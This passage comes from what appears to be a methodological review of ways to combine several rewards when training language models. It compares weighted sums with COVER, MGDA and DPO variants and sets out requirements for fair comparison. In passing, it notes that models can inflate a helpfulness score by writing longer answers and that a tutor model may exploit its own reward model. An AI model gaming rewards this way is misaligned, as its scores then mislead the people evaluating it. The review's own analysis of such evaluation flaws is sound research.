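Lu and Jiang tried other fixed weights on an instruction-following task with three rewards. The first was the share of instructions followed. The second, called helpfulness, increased with word count up to 150 words, and the third was again brevity relative to the running average. The weights below are in the same order as the columns, and the starting scores are approximate.

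| Method | Helpfulness | Instructions followed | Brevity | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Sum, equal weights | 0.715 | 0.693 | 0.904 | 0.771 |
| Sum, 0.45 / 0.30 / 0.25 | 0.954 | 0.626 | 0.923 | 0.834 |
| Sum, 0.55 / 0.25 / 0.20 | 0.993 | 0.612 | 0.957 | 0.854 |
| COVER | 0.729 | 0.714 | 0.890 | 0.778 |
| Dynamic | 0.718 | 0.707 | 0.899 | 0.775 |
| MGDA | 1.000 | 0.541 | 0.959 | 0.833 |

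On this task, changing two or three numbers in a weighted sum was enough to get a higher mean than any of the advanced methods, including those missing from this table. The sum with the highest mean, which puts the most weight on helpfulness, also improved both helpfulness and instruction-following over their starting levels, whereas equal weights and COVER left helpfulness slightly lower. Brevity starts at its maximum, so it can only stay the same or fall.

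Lu and Jiang interpret the results differently, emphasising that models trained with COVER followed more instructions than those trained with any of the fixed sums, and that the unequal weights increased helpfulness but reduced instruction-following. That is a good reason to prefer COVER if following instructions matters most. However, the Lagrangian method, which sets minimum levels for some objectives, scored even higher on instruction-following, at 0.755, though much lower on brevity.

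They also trained a version with each weight fixed at its average from COVER's training. COVER followed more instructions than this version, 0.714 compared with 0.676, which they take as evidence that the timing of the weight changes matters. But COVER scored lower on helpfulness, 0.729 compared with 0.764, so it may simply have reached a different compromise.

The mean scores are not fully comparable across methods, because the brevity reward compares each response with earlier ones from the same run. A score of 0.9 can therefore correspond to different lengths under different methods. A model can also easily raise its helpfulness score by writing more. The experiment shows that equal weights can be a poor choice even for maximising an equally weighted mean, but it does not show that any of these models gave better answers.

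### What a fair comparison needs

Advanced methods should be compared with a weighted average of standardised scores, with the weights tuned. Developers often choose a setting for an advanced method after several trials, so they should try as many different sets of weights for the average. The choice of tuning data also matters. When Williams fitted weights to human preferences, the score for avoiding sycophancy got a negative weight, because people had tended to choose the more sycophantic responses.

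Comparisons should give each method equal compute, including trial runs, calls to judge models and extra gradient calculations. *STAGE* (2026), a method for 15 criteria, trains its main baselines on the same pool of 20,000 prompts for the same 600 PPO steps. One baseline is an equally weighted sum of all 15 scores, which the paper calls "Reward Soups", although that name usually refers to merging separately trained models.

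Several training runs are necessary because one failed run can decide a comparison. In Lu and Jiang's tests on a 7B model, the equally weighted sum had a mean final accuracy of 0.299 with a standard deviation of 0.212 across three runs. COVER's most reliable setting reached 0.449, but the same setting had made no difference at 1.5B. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks for this kind of problem by training twice on the same equally weighted average, using two independently written programs to calculate the reward. The combination rule can't explain any difference between those runs.

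The final evaluator should be different from the one that supplied the training reward. In *PEARL* (2026), which trains an AI tutor, a new way of aggregating advantages raised the average tutoring score from 88.6 to 91.0. The project's own reward model gave those scores, so part of the gain could come from the tutor exploiting that model better.

Researchers should also report every metric, because a summary can hide large differences. In the submarine task, Shah and Jeewa found that weighted sums and two other methods ended with similar hypervolume, which measures how much of the space of possible scores a set of solutions covers. Yet weighted sums tend to miss the intermediate treasures.

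The next table compares five studies with these requirements.

| Study | Standardised average with tuned weights | Equal training budget | Several runs | Separate evaluator | Every metric reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams | Weights fitted to human choices | Yes | Apparently one per rule | Yes | No, overall preference only |
| Kurin and colleagues | Equal weights, with tuned regularisation | The sum needed less | Ten on the two-task dataset | Yes, held-out labels | Mostly averages over tasks |
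| Liu and colleagues (GDPO) | Raw sum, with several length weights in maths | Yes | Five for tool calling | Separate benchmarks, similar scoring | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues (saturation-aware weights) | Standardised, but weights not tuned | Not for GRPO | Two or three in one test | Separate benchmarks, similar scoring | Yes |
| Lu and Jiang | Equal weights, plus three other sets on one task | Same steps, but gradient methods cost more | Three in the main tables | No, same rules | Yes |

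None of the five has the full baseline in the first column, which is the most serious gap. Without it, a gain over the average may only mean that the scores needed rescaling or that equal weights were a bad choice. Setting weights automatically is still valuable if it saves a developer many trial runs, even if some weighted average could reach the same result.

### The missing test for DPO

The main language-model tests of MODPO, SIPO, RACO and MOPO didn't include a basic baseline, ordinary DPO on averaged scores. In the image experiment by Tamboli and colleagues, majority voting beat a standardised sum, but they gave every metric equal weight and used the same metrics for training and testing.

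Scarlatos and colleagues left more complex ways of combining their metrics for future work. The follow-up by Duan and colleagues didn't test any either, but it changed how the preference pairs were made. The pupil's real message was always the preferred one. To generate the rejected messages, the researchers gave the simulator a profile of a pupil with a different level of knowledge, then used the metrics only to select messages that differed enough from the real one.

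These pairs seem to have helped with the sparse Errors reward. In a test on one split of the data, adding this DPO stage to a simulator that already had pupil profiles raised Errors from 0.115 to 0.143 and Correctness from 0.436 to 0.457. In the original study, DPO on the average reward lowered Errors on the full test set. The two studies used different data, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that the choice of responses to compare may matter as much as the rule for ranking them.

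Researchers could test combination rules directly on the original tutoring data. They could relabel the same pairs using the raw average, a standardised average, several sets of weights and a majority vote, then train on an equal number of pairs for each rule. This would take fairly little compute, at about 73 weight updates per run.

Comparing combination rules would require repeated runs and the full test set, which has about 3,900 turns for the Acts metric. If two models got different results on a fifth of those turns, the 95% margin of error on the gap between them would be about 1.4 percentage points, even before counting variation between training runs. DPO on the average raised Acts by only 1.2 points over SFT, so a single run per rule probably wouldn't be enough to distinguish a slightly better rule from chance.
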